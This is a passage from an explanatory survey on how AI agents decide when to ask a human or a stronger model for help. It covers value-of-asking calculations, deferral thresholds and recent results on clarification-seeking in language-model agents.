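A perfect novelty detector uses all ten requests in the painted corridor and prevents 0.1 errors on average. A perfect error predictor uses them on the door numbers and prevents none, because the mentor knows no more about them than the agent does. Ten random requests include one doorway on average and prevent about 0.26 errors, more than either method. Asking at the doorways is best, although they are neither the most novel situation nor the one with the most errors.

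The right yardstick for a request is therefore the improvement it brings:

value of asking = expected result with help − expected result without help − cost of the request

With a fixed budget for help, the agent should ask for it where the value of asking is highest. That value has to reflect the result of the whole episode, because help now can change every later step. In CoinRun, the value is high at a ledge below the coin. It is much lower at the right-hand wall, since the mentor would need many steps to bring the character back, if there is a way back. The rules trained on the altered levels did so well because their training directly rewarded them for how much asking improved the result.

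An engineer who can run trials with a mentor could estimate how much help improves results by having the agent ask at random, then comparing results with and without help in each kind of situation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies a related idea to a robot that explores an area. The robot learns a rule for when to ask, based on predictions of how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. In simulation, this rule beat a simple threshold, a score built from such predictions, and LinUCB, a standard method for learning which option suits which situation. A user study with a real robot found better exploration and a lower workload, but it covered only one task and environment.

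### Language models that decide when to ask

An agent built on a language model can ask for help in plain words, and its wrong actions may be just as harmful. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the expected harm from an error against the use of a person's time, much as Chow's rule does for classifiers. If an error is ten times as bad as a consultation, the agent should hand over the decision when its chance of error exceeds 10%. This assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, handing over reduces the chance of error only by the difference between the agent's error rate and the person's, so the threshold rises to 15%. The paper finds that overconfident models hand over too few decisions and underconfident ones too many, and that behaviour varies substantially between models.

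Evidence on when models ask for help is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that follow a partner's instructions for placing pieces. Three models asked more often when they were less sure which piece the partner meant, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to tell whether they did so at the right times. By contrast, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

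Some recent methods explicitly calculate the value of asking. REVOIR, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), compares the expected value of a question, minus its cost, with the value of acting immediately. Without any training, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than always asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds the option of searching for the answer. It proves that, for a single task, the best plan is to search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. That number depends on the costs and on when a person is available.

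When the helper is a stronger model, the agent can hand over the problem partway through its reasoning. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a decision about when to stop. The agent learns from labelled examples to estimate its chance of success, instead of reading the estimate directly from its entropy, and keeps updating it. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule compares this estimate with a threshold that changes over time.

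Training can also improve an agent's choice of when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives an agent 0.3 points for a question about a listed obstacle to the task and deducts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Agents trained this way asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the skill carried over to another domain. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask each other for help, and a learned filter decides which requests to send. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the agents completed 62.8% of tasks with the filter and 56.7% when every request went through. The filter also lowered the cost slightly.

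A language model can also make the same mistake as the CoinRun agent if a request has two readings and the model is confident about how to carry out one of them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the model give two ratings at each step, one for how much the request leaves open and one for its confidence in the next action. If the first rating reaches a threshold, the model must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action. This can help only if the model detects the second reading, just as a monitor in CoinRun needs some record of where the coin is.
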